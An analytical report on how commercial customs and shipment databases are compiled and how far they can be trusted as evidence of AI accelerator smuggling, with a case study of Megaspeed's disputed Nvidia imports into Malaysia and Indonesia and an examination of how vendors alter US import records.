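# Commercial trade and customs databases as evidence of AI chip flows: where the records come from and who can check them

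## How a customs filing becomes a searchable commercial record

Commercial trade databases are subscription services that gather customs declarations and carriers' shipping papers from many countries and let customers search them by company, product or route. Most customers are businesses looking for suppliers, buyers or sales leads, but arms-control researchers were also using the databases long before AI hardware became a concern. In *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data*, Godsey and Lincy (2017) describe how their organisation, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, discovered in 2009 that a Chinese company under a US import ban was still making dozens of sales to the United States through a subordinate firm that nobody had connected to it. The US Treasury then added that firm's name to its sanctions list.

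Journalists and research groups now search the same kind of records for AI accelerators and AI servers. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI training and use, and AI servers are complete computers that hold several accelerators, commonly eight. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China since October 2022, but many have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of H100s) were smuggled there through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department responded to diversion through third countries by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.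 The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

Officials have few direct ways to track where chips go. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted six US export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and noted that outside researchers lack access to private business data. Purchased shipment records provide some of the missing information. States that agreed to limit AI computing power would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Each would want to know how many accelerators the others had acquired, and imports are among the few signs an outsider might be able to see.

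### The papers behind one shipment

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells forty AI servers to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The manufacturer writes a commercial invoice that names the buyer, the goods and the price. Nobody outside the sale has looked at the invoice when the manufacturer hands the crates to a carrier. The carrier issues a bill of lading if the crates go by sea, or an air waybill if they go by air, as costly electronics often do. Either document describes the cargo and names its shipper and recipient. The carrier can count and weigh the crates but seldom opens them, so the description of the contents comes from the shipper.

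The manufacturer, or a broker acting for it, files an export declaration for the shipment with Taiwanese customs. The buyer or its broker files an import declaration with Malaysian customs. Each declaration lists the goods, their commodity code, their value, the parties and the countries involved. The two declarations for the same forty servers can differ because different people write them for different authorities.

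Customs officers may ask for the invoice or open the crates, but they usually do neither. In *DEFEND*, a Delft University of Technology proposal for a new freight-declaration system, Vos, Overweel and colleagues (2018) report that customs agencies can audit about 1 percent of incoming containers. The agencies choose which containers to audit by estimating risk, largely from what traders and carriers have told them. Vos and colleagues also criticise the bill of lading because it summarises information that others hold and omits the other ports through which a container may have travelled. That omission matters for chips because the suspicion is often about re-export, in which a buyer sends imported goods on to another country without substantial change. Penalties partly make up for the lack of inspection. Under the US manifest statute (*19 USC 1431*, OpenJurist), any party responsible for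 an irregularity in a manifest or in bill of lading data is liable to a fine.

### How vendors obtain the records

A shipment-record vendor is a company that collects, cleans and sells access to customs declarations or bills of lading. Its records differ by country. American records come from ships' manifests, the cargo lists that carriers submit on arrival. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, lists the 22 fields that customs releases, including the vessel, the ports, the weight, a description of the goods and the names of shipper and consignee, but not the value or commodity code. For Indonesia, ImportGenius' *Indonesia Import & Export Data* offers the customs declarations themselves, with declaration number and date, importer, exporter, declared value, freight, insurance and duties. An analyst can therefore add up dollar values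 from the Indonesian records, while any dollar figure given for an American sea shipment must come from outside those 22 fields.

Vendors collect records that an authority must publish by law, buy or license them from an authority, or get them from someone who passes them on unofficially.

The United States is the clearest case of publication required by law. Customs compiles manifest data every day and supplies it to anyone who pays the production cost. Pakistan has also put the manifests of arriving ships on a searchable government website, according to Godsey and Lincy. The American data have gaps that matter for tracking chips. An importer can ask customs to withhold its name and its suppliers' names for two years, and can renew the request. For exports, the regulation forbids copying the foreign recipient's name, so the public records do not show who abroad received the cargo. The public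 data also exclude air cargo, so a rack of servers flown into the United States does not appear in them. Panjiva and ImportGenius, two of the largest vendors, sued to obtain air manifests and lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020). Congress had extended the disclosure rule to aircraft in July 1996, then passed a badly drafted correction three months later that left the statute's meaning unclear. The judges concluded that it covers only ships.

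When an authority sells or licenses its records, the arrangement is harder to document because the contract is private. ImportGenius mentions direct relationships with customs authorities and other data vendors, as well as unnamed "proprietary sources", but does not say which sources supply data for which countries.

In unofficial acquisition, records leave a customs system without the authority's permission and reach the market through intermediaries. India's revenue secretary, Tarun Bajaj, told reporters in 2022 that unauthorised sale and purchase of trade data had come to light, Fortune India reported, and the government made publication a crime. The provision, lawx.in's *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962*, sets a penalty of up to six months in prison for publishing a shipment's value, classification or quantity in a way that identifies the trader. Parliament narrowed the first draft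 after criticism. Khaitan & Co's *Union Budget 2022* (2022) explains that the enacted version applies only where publication identifies the trader, and that it exempts disclosures the law requires or the trader authorises. According to Mondaq's *Availability of Import Data*, nobody could obtain Indian trade data from private sources after the change, but several vendors still list India. They may have traders' authorisation, older records or a legal theory about selling from abroad, but a coverage list alone does not show which.

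The same uncertainty applies to Southeast Asia. Trade Data Pro's *How can I obtain trade data for countries like China, Indonesia, Malaysia* says that those countries and Singapore do not disclose their customs data, and offers "mirror data" instead, meaning records from their trading partners. TradeInt's *From 5 Billion to 8 Billion Import Export Database* advertises Malaysian, Vietnamese and Indonesian records as exclusive and hard to access. These claims conflict unless the exclusive records come through a route the authorities do not acknowledge or are themselves partner-country data under another name. Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore are three of the five countries the November rule names.

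### The main vendors

S&P Global's *Essential Supply Chain Intelligence Starts With Panjiva* claims 2 billion shipment records from 22 source countries. The records for a listed country may not be current. China is listed, but WRDS's *Analyze Global Trade Data with Panjiva*, the page through which universities access the data, gives the Chinese coverage as 2011 to 2018, which ends four years before the first chip controls.

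Sayari (2025) draws mostly on bills of lading and links them to company registries, so users can trace a shipment to the people behind the recipient. Descartes Datamyne's *Asia & Australasia Coverage* distinguishes countries where it has declarations with company names from those where it has only totals. Big Trade Data, a less well-known vendor, supplied the Malaysian and Indonesian customs records behind Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to Crypto News Navigator's repost, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion cases, so a good part of the public evidence on chip smuggling depends on records compiled by one vendor.

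| Vendor | Countries it names | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Panjiva (S&P Global) | United States, Brazil, Central and South America, China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Philippines, Sri Lanka, Turkey, Vietnam | China 2011–2018 only, according to WRDS |
| ImportGenius | United States, Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, Kazakhstan, India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Vietnam, Cameroon, twelve Latin American countries; Indonesia on a separate page | No Malaysia |
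| Sayari | More than 70 jurisdictions, including China, Mexico and India | Mostly bills of lading |
| Descartes Datamyne (Asia and Australasia) | India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Vietnam with company names | Totals only for China, Japan, South Korea and Australia |
| Big Trade Data | Malaysia and Indonesia, in the Megaspeed reporting | Route of acquisition unknown |
| TradeInt | More than 200 countries claimed; Malaysia, Vietnam and Indonesia among its "exclusive" ones | Marketing claim |
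| Trade Data Pro | China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore through partners' records | No filings from those countries themselves |

Vendors also alter what they collect. Panjiva standardises units, assigns tariff codes and decides which differently spelled names belong to the same firm. ImportGenius uses machine learning to fill in missing details. Users search the records through a form. In an example from Sayari's guide, an investigator looking for phones that a Miami wholesaler has sent to Ecuador enters commodity code 8517.13, a country of arrival and a date range, and gets a table of shipments with buyers and product descriptions. Downloads stop at 3,000 rows, so anyone with a larger result has to split it by date and join the files.

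### Commodity codes and national totals

The code in that search is a commodity code, or HS code, which classifies goods under the Harmonized System. Its first six digits have the same meaning in every country that uses the system, and countries add further digits for their own purposes. American statistics use ten digits, according to the catalogue entry for Nashville Public Library's *USA Trade Online*. Computers fall under heading 8471, parts for computers under 8473 and integrated circuits under 8542. No six-digit code separates an AI server from an ordinary one. An analyst must identify AI servers by looking for model names in the free-text description, which the trader wrote, or infer them from price and weight.

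Statistical agencies add up declarations by code, partner country and month, and publish the totals, without names, as aggregate national statistics. These count goods that cross the border whether or not anyone has sold them, at least under the American definition in *Trade Data & Analysis*, an archived US government guide, so a company that ships servers to its own data centre adds to the figure. Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* reports, from Taiwanese data, that $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the family of chips that includes Nvidia's accelerators, went to Malaysia in April 2025. The total for January to April was $6.45 billion, 32 percent more than in the whole of 2024.

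A sceptic can look up a figure like that in the official tables. The figure does not show which companies bought the processors, which models they were, or whether they stayed in Malaysia. Shipment records can include the buyer's name and sometimes the model, but only for countries whose filings a vendor has managed to get, and only for readers with access.

### Four questions about a finding

Arguments about trade data tend to conflate four questions that need separate answers: whether a record is authentic, whether the declaration was true, whether the dataset is complete, and whether someone else can repeat the analysis.

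A record is authentic if a trader or carrier really filed it and nobody has changed it since. Someone who doubts a record of an American sea shipment can order the same day's file from customs and compare the two. If a record left a customs system unofficially, the customs authority has no reason to help and may deny that the record exists. The doubter then needs the record's provenance, the documented path from the person who filed it to the person who cites it. Naming the vendor documents only the last part of that path.

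An authentic customs declaration can still be deliberately false. Grunewald and Fist cite press interviews in which Chinese chip sellers described relabelling shipments as tea or toys. The customs record of such a shipment would have a real filing number and date but list the goods as tea, so an analyst searching for "H100" would not find it.

False labels, like the gaps already described, make the records incomplete, and how much is missing is usually unknown. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and judged its figures almost certainly too low. By comparison, US prosecutors allege that employees of one server maker, Supermicro,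 diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Shipment records are therefore much better at showing that some trade took place than at showing how much, and an empty search result is weak evidence that none did. For example, a search for China's 2024 imports in the Panjiva edition that WRDS describes would find none.

A finding from a trade database is reproducible if someone else can obtain the same data, repeat the steps and reach the same result. One obstacle is the price of access. In 2017, Godsey and Lincy found subscriptions ranging from about $100 to more than $600 a month, and a price of $25,000 for six months of American data in bulk, with terms that could limit sharing. Journalists can sometimes get free access, according to *ImportGenius*, an entry in the guide to research tools published by the investigative group Bellingcat. The second analyst also needs the first one's search terms,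 dates and company-matching decisions, and a database that has not changed in the meantime. Even an exact repetition doesn't show that the declarations are true, because both analysts may be using the same false invoices.

How much of this an author must document depends on who has to accept the result. A newspaper has to satisfy its editors and lawyers. A claim that a state has broken a limit on AI computing power would have to withstand scrutiny from that state's experts, who want it to fail. A finding is treaty-grade if it is documented well enough that those experts could test it and would have to answer it. Without access to the records, they can dismiss the charge without examining it, and other governments cannot tell whether the experts are stalling or have a fair complaint.

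## Megaspeed's imports in two commercial databases

Megaspeed buys Nvidia hardware, runs it in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents out the computing power. One of its main customers is Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, explains that US rules allow a company to rent accelerators to Chinese customers as long as the hardware stays outside China. Sending them to China would require a licence. Whether Megaspeed broke these rules therefore depends largely on where the hardware is, and import records are the main public evidence of how much it had.

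In October 2025, The New York Times used ImportGenius to put the purchases of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary at nearly $2 billion. In December 2025, Bloomberg used Big Trade Data's Malaysian and Indonesian records to report that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That hardware contained at least 136,000 accelerators (graphics processing units, or GPUs), more than half of them Blackwells, the generation after the H100.

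### Why one total is more than twice the other

Bloomberg's total is at least $2.6 billion higher than the Times's. Some of the difference arises because Bloomberg also counted Indonesia. Indonesia is unlikely to explain all of it, because Megaspeed would have had to import more there than into Malaysia, which hosts most of the company's operations, according to Crypto News Navigator's repost.

The source of ImportGenius's information may matter more, because Malaysia is not on its list of countries. The Times may have found the subsidiary in other countries' export filings, which sometimes name the foreign buyer. That search would miss every shipment from a country ImportGenius does not cover. Taiwan, a major producer of AI servers, is not on its list either, so a large shortfall would be expected. Alternatively, ImportGenius may hold Malaysian declarations that it does not advertise. Two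 vendors would then be selling different versions of the same country's customs records, and the discrepancy would need an explanation.

The dates covered by the records could explain almost all of the difference or very little. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for chip exports to Southeast Asia, later scrapped by the Trump administration, was due to start. A search ending in April would therefore miss much of what a search ending in July would find. The Times published in October, but its records may have stopped months earlier.

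If they ran through June, later imports can explain less than half of the difference. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. Even if all of those chips arrived by November 2025 and the Times's figure includes none of them, they account for about 30 percent of the $2.6 billion difference.

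The newspapers also counted different companies, since the Times figure is for one subsidiary and Bloomberg's is for Megaspeed as a whole. In November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates, so hardware might have been imported under at least seven company names. A search for one name misses goods declared under the others, unless the vendor has already linked the names. Nobody outside the two newsrooms can say how much this contributed to the difference between their figures.

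Differences in product definitions probably explain less of the gap. Bloomberg counted "Nvidia hardware", which could include networking equipment and complete racks as well as accelerators. If the Times counted more narrowly, the extra equipment would have to make up 57 percent of Bloomberg's total to explain the whole difference. That share is implausibly high, because accelerators are normally the most expensive part of an AI server.

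A reader cannot tell how these causes combine without knowing which countries' filings ImportGenius supplied, the last date in each search, the company names and the search terms. It would also help to know whether the values include freight and insurance. With those details, a subscriber to both services could compare the shipments month by month and find those that appear in only one database.

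A rough calculation shows that the Times's total of $2 billion is too low for the company as a whole. That amount would buy about 59,000 GPUs at about $33,800 each, the average price implied by Bloomberg's totals, or 80,000 at $25,000 each, the price implied by one all-H100 case in Epoch AI's table of diversion allegations. Nvidia itself counted about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. If the Times's total had been the only one available, Megaspeed would have seemed to own more GPUs than it had bought, and there would have been no apparent shortfall to ask about.

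### 136,000 GPUs imported and 86,000 on site

The 86,000 figure comes from inspections that Nvidia carried out and described to US officials. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as saying that Nvidia catalogued "Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". Subtracting that from 136,000 leaves 50,000.

The subtraction is less exact than it looks. Bloomberg's 136,000 is a minimum, and the 86,000 is converted from Nvidia's count of servers and racks. The customs figure may also be a conversion, because someone had to calculate the number of GPUs for every line that did not state it. A declaration for "10 servers" means 80 GPUs if each server holds eight, while one for ten of Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks means 720.

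Nvidia's public position changed slightly in late 2025. In mid-November it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". By mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing. Megaspeed denied any diversion, said it followed US export controls and referred further questions to Nvidia. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

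Some independent evidence supports the idea that hardware was sitting unused. US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025), which took the detail from the Times. Nvidia has pointed only to storage as an explanation, but the way the two numbers were produced allows for several others.

| Where the 50,000 could be | Reason to consider it | What would settle it |
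|---|---|---|
| In storage | Nvidia inspected warehouses; US officials saw boxed chips | Nvidia's warehouse total |
| At sites Nvidia did not visit | Megaspeed's own account of its facilities differs from Nvidia's; a 2024 presentation to investors mentions a large cluster in an unnamed "specific area" | A complete list of sites |
| Delivered after the count | Blackwells arrived in November 2025; $787 million buys about 23,000 GPUs at the average price | The dates of Nvidia's visits |
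| On site but owned by someone else | Nvidia's count covers hardware that Megaspeed owned | Purchase and lease contracts |
| Resold lawfully outside China | A cloud company can sell surplus equipment | Sales and export records |
| Nowhere, because the records count some servers twice | A server moved from Malaysia to Indonesia is an import in both countries | Serial numbers, or the full shipment list |
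| Nowhere, because of a conversion error | At least one of the two totals converts servers and racks into GPUs | The model and quantity in each declaration |
| In China | A Chinese company using Megaspeed's branding advertised jobs near Shanghai working on restricted GPUs | An export record, or a traced machine |

Warehouse stock could account for all 50,000, and Nvidia could have shown this by publishing one number. Late deliveries could account for less than half, and only if Nvidia did its count before any of the imports made after the cut-off. Double counting is a known risk when adding two countries' imports together, as Bloomberg did to get its total, but its size is hard to estimate. Diversion remains plausible, particularly given the job advertisements, but customs records of imports into Malaysia and Indonesia cannot show it because they do not cover what happens after the goods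 arrive.

The reported number of Blackwells makes the gap harder to interpret. If more than half of the 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, Megaspeed imported at least 68,000 Blackwells and fewer than 68,000 older GPUs. Nvidia's staff reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the data centres. If the 86,000 GPUs were all in those data centres, about 80,000 must have been older models, at least 12,000 more than the customs records show Megaspeed importing.

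The numbers are easiest to reconcile if the 86,000 already includes Blackwells in warehouses, but then warehouses cannot also explain the missing 50,000. If it does not include them, either the customs total omits many older GPUs, Megaspeed bought some from companies that had already imported them, or the reported figures describe visits on different dates. Each possibility changes the size of the gap. If Nvidia never found most of the Blackwells, more than 60,000 of the most valuable chips are unaccounted for, and a surplus of older ones makes the overall gap look smaller.

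### How others repeated the figures

Cotton's letter reached the Commerce Secretary four days after the Times article appeared. It opens by describing Megaspeed as "yet another case of diversion" and closes by asking the department to investigate whether anything was wrong. The letter cites the article in a footnote but does not mention ImportGenius, so an official would not learn from the letter that the purchase total came from a commercial database. It also relays that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia after Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg later found imports after that cut-off, which complicates the account, though the hardware could have come from Nvidia's partners or earlier orders.

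Some publications introduced small errors when they repeated the $4.6 billion figure. C4ADS dates the imports from 2022 to 2025, although Megaspeed was founded in 2023. It also credits the figure to both Bloomberg and the Times, although the Times had published one less than half as large. Thairath Online says the imports were many thousands of times larger than the $5.7 million in cash that Megaspeed held at the end of 2023, but the ratio is about 800. *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network* (Connor, 2026) put the total in a headline about restricted chips being funnelled into China. A reader could easily mistake the $4.6 billion for the value of smuggled goods, but it is the value of everything Megaspeed imported. At the average price, the 50,000 disputed GPUs are worth about $1.7 billion.

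None of these publications checked the total against customs records of its own, so their agreement is no evidence that it is right.

The most consequential use of the figure is in Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chips smuggled to China, which lists publicly alleged cases, including the 50,000 GPUs allegedly missing from Megaspeed. Epoch AI converted these to 111,000 H100-equivalents by assuming that 80 percent were B200s, a Blackwell model. The only larger case in the table, Supermicro's at about 141,000, comes from a criminal indictment. Epoch AI treats the Megaspeed case as less certain. It writes that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall, and its model allows the amount Megaspeed diverted to be zero, while Supermicro's range starts at $1.25 billion.

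The model estimates the total in two ways. One starts from the alleged cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales them up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's median assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, so each chip accepted as diverted counts as about four. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for that assumption, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The median estimate from this method is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

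The other method starts from the Chinese grey market. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the estimated number of chips each one handles in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that buyers bring in without a reseller. The median from this method is about 700,000 chips. For both methods, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input to produce a range of possible totals. It then averages the two sets of results, giving more weight to the first method, to get an overall median of 660,000 and a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

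Megaspeed affects only the first method, where it accounts for about 111,000 of the table's 282,000 H100-equivalents before any scaling up. That entry could be too small. Epoch AI's assumptions imply 40,000 missing Blackwells, but if Nvidia found only a few thousand of the 68,000 or more imported, the true number is over 60,000. If the Blackwells are in warehouses, the right entry may be close to zero. The interval is wide enough to cover either outcome, but the 111,000 figure alone doesn't show this uncertainty. It also depends on a count by Nvidia, which sells the chips, as well as on Big Trade Data's records.

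### What came to light in late 2026

In November 2026, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department had halted its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). On 17 November, the Commerce and Justice Departments published a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, without identifying the reports. According to the statement, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, its agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

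The statement shows that US suspicion of Megaspeed began before either newspaper searched the databases. It does not give a quantity of chips, mention customs records or announce charges against the company. Investigators who obtained Nvidia's sales records in 2025 should be able to check Bloomberg's total, at least for hardware that Nvidia can trace through its partners. They have not said whether the total is right.

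A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department acted over concerns that the companies had diverted advanced accelerators to China, according to Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. A listing is an administrative decision and does not require a conviction. It makes diversion a more credible explanation for the missing GPUs, but does not show how many of the 50,000 went to China.

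Megaspeed responded before the listing by hiring an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and review its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Cheong's *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026) reports that Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean director of Megaspeed, announced the review and said the company had cooperated with the Commerce Department. A census could confirm or rule out most of the explanations in the table above if it recorded the serial number, location and owner of every GPU and let outsiders check a sample. If the firm published only a total, few people would be persuaded, because Megaspeed is paying for the work.

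Malaysia is running two inquiries, and only one is clearly about Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that police have been investigating alleged chip diversion through the country since April 2025. They are asking whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as fronts. The trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, re-exported chips it had imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

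In December 2025 the same ministry had seen no clear evidence of violations. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports that the ministry now says the companies involved have not been cleared, and that it wants to establish whether chips brought into Malaysia, "if any", left lawfully. The ministry has not publicly accepted that the imports took place, although Malaysian customs should hold the original declarations behind the records that Big Trade Data sells and could quickly confirm or refute most of Bloomberg's total.

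The Singapore charges announced on 13 November are separate from the Megaspeed inquiry. Prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, the director of a Singapore company, over the purchase of 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). He was the fifth person charged in that investigation. Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* covers both cases but treats them as separate matters. Epoch AI's table gives Aperia its own entry, of about 10,000 chips, so adding the 917 servers to Megaspeed's total would count them twice.

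Other reports from the same months are harder to connect to Megaspeed. Journalists reported restricted chips in Shanghai, and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. Serial numbers are stronger evidence than anything in a trade database because they connect a particular machine to a particular sale, while a customs declaration usually connects a company only to a quantity of similar goods. The tracing would support the case against Megaspeed if the customer was SpeedMatrix or had bought from SpeedMatrix. Otherwise it is evidence about Malaysia as a route, but not about Megaspeed's 50,000 GPUs.

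Outside evidence most strongly supports the claim that Megaspeed acquired a very large number of accelerators. Nvidia's own count, which does not depend on the customs records, is about 86,000. The other 50,000 appear only in Big Trade Data's records, and events in Malaysia have made it harder to explain where those records came from. A Malaysian minister admitted that the country lacked proper records of its chip customers, and in December 2026 Malaysia asked the United States for the names of importers. Yet a commercial vendor claims to have compiled Malaysian customs declarations detailed enough to total one company's imports.

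Both could be true. Officials searching by commodity code might not find AI servers, which share their codes with ordinary servers, while a vendor's customer searching descriptions for "Nvidia" would find them. The ministry may also lack easy access to the customs service's files. Alternatively, the vendor's Malaysian records may have come from somewhere other than Malaysian customs. Big Trade Data could rule that out by documenting how it obtained them.

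## What vendors change in United States import records

Vendors change records before selling them, so knowing where a vendor got its records would remove only some of the doubt about them. Outsiders cannot compare Big Trade Data's Malaysian records with the originals, but US customs sells its original data on sea imports, which outsiders can compare with the cleaned editions that several vendors sell.

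*Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2022), by a team mostly from the Federal Reserve Board, examines Panjiva's edition of the records for economists considering it. Customs releases 22 fields for each record, and Panjiva's version has about 70. Some of the extra fields only split an address into street, city and postcode. Others contain Panjiva's own judgements or estimates, including an identity number for each company, a commodity code, the container volume and a dollar value.

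### How closely the totals match official figures

Flaaen and colleagues compared Panjiva's 2019 container volumes with the ports' own figures, both measured in twenty-foot equivalent units. They were within about 3 percent at Los Angeles, Long Beach, Newark, Savannah and Houston, and about 6 percent too high at Seattle and Tacoma. Between 2009 and 2021, Panjiva's volumes also rose and fell closely with the Census Bureau's figures for the value of containerised sea imports.

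Panjiva and Census data agree less well on the weight of cargo arriving at individual ports. Panjiva's figure is 65 percent higher than the Census figure for Los Angeles and 35 percent lower for neighbouring Long Beach. For the two ports combined, the difference is only 3 percent, so the discrepancy is mostly in which port is recorded as receiving the cargo. Flaaen and colleagues recommend treating the two ports as one.

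These comparisons suggest that Panjiva captures nearly all containerised sea imports. They provide little evidence about whether it assigns each shipment to the right company, which investigations of chip purchases usually depend on. These assignments are hard to test because the Census Bureau keeps its company-level records confidential.

The fields that identify companies and give values are missing most often. The table gives the percentage of US import records in Panjiva that lacked each field in selected years.

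| Year | Recipient's identity number | Shipper's identity number | Commodity code | Dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| 2010 | 33.0 | 32.5 | 38.7 | 64.7 |
| 2012 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 3.3 | 64.6 |
| 2013 | 10.3 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 64.3 |
| 2021 | 19.3 | 34.1 | 3.6 | 67.5 |

A problem with the data feed explains the missing commodity codes in 2010. The share of records without a recipient's identity number fell by more than 22 percentage points between 2012 and 2013. Flaaen and colleagues say that companies' requests to withhold their names contribute to such swings, but a fall this abrupt could also come from a change in Panjiva's processing. Anyone counting a company's shipments across those two years might mistake better identification for growth.

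### Duplicates and amended manifests

About 4 percent of shipments in the customs data share a bill of lading number with another shipment. Some may be duplicates, but some have different arrival dates while the other fields match. Suppose two records have the same number, each lists twenty AI servers, and the arrival dates are two days apart. Twenty servers arrived if someone entered the same crates twice, but forty arrived if the carrier delivered the cargo in two parts. A vendor that removes every record with a repeated bill number will count twenty in both cases, while a vendor that removes a record only when the date also matches will count forty.

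Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for cargo owners, create another kind of overlap. The carrier issues a master bill to the forwarder, and the forwarder issues a house bill to each owner. S&P Global's *PIERS FAQ* explains that PIERS, the company's other database of US shipments, combines details from both for imports. If a vendor counted both kinds of bill, a master bill for forty servers and its house bills for twenty-five and fifteen would add up to eighty. If it kept only the master bill, the total would be right but the forwarder would look like the buyer. Forwarders are prominent in Panjiva's data, where the logistics company Expeditors International was the largest recipient in 2020, with 5.4 percent of container volume. For US exports, only master bills are public.

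PIERS also divides a shared container's volume among its bills of lading by weight. If a forty-foot container holds 5 tonnes of servers and 15 tonnes of steel cabinets, PIERS assigns the servers a quarter of the volume. The national total stays correct, but the volume assigned to the servers depends on how much the other cargo weighs.

Amendments can change a total by much more. The daily customs file contains every manifest transaction from the previous 24 hours, according to eCFR, so a correction can appear in a later file than the original. Suppose a carrier reports 400 servers by mistake and corrects it to 40 two days later. A vendor that replaces the first record will count 40, one that keeps both will count 440, and one that discards the correction as a duplicate will count 400. S&P Global gives no rule for amendments in its FAQ, but says that PIERS checks dates, ports and ships against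 customs' vessel logs, and that import records from the past week have often not yet been checked this way.

The number of rows also depends on what the customer asks for. Panjiva's *Data sources* explains that for some countries, including Mexico, customers can choose between one record per shipment and one per item. A delivery of servers, switches and cables could therefore be one row or three.

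### Company names

Panjiva's software often has to combine thousands of different spellings of a single business's name, according to *Ship to Shore* (Tortoriello, Oyeniyi and colleagues, 2020), a research paper from Panjiva's owner, S&P Global.

An invented company, Alder Compute Inc., receives 60 servers under its correct name and 40 under the misspelling "Alder Cmpute". An unrelated office supplier, Alder Computers LLC, receives 25. Software that accepts only exact name matches will find 60 of Alder Compute's 100 servers, while software that accepts any similar name will find 125, including the office supplier's 25. Comparing addresses would help, unless both companies use the same forwarder's warehouse.

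Connecting a company to its owners is harder still. Only 10 to 15 percent of shippers and recipients in Panjiva's US import data have a number linking them to S&P's company database, so finding the parent of an unfamiliar server buyer usually requires other sources.

Vendors also differ in how much matching they do. ImportGenius' undated webinar announcement, *Global trade intelligence in the age of AI*, lists company matching among the service's new features. If The New York Times searched for Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary before ImportGenius introduced this feature, reporters would have had to find each spelling of its name themselves, and any they missed would have lowered their $2 billion total.

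### Commodity codes and dollar values

American manifest forms require a description of the goods but not a commodity code. If the shipper has typed a code into the description, Panjiva copies it. Otherwise, its algorithm chooses one based on the description. Panjiva marks the codes that its algorithm chose.

The algorithm can assign the wrong code even when the shipper has described the cargo honestly. If a shipper describes forty AI servers as "rack systems, 40 pcs", the algorithm might classify them as metal furniture, and a search for computers under heading 8471 would miss them. It might also put forty empty cabinets described as "server racks" under 8471, and the search would then count forty servers that do not exist. A bill can also cover several products, so even a sensible code may describe only part of the cargo.

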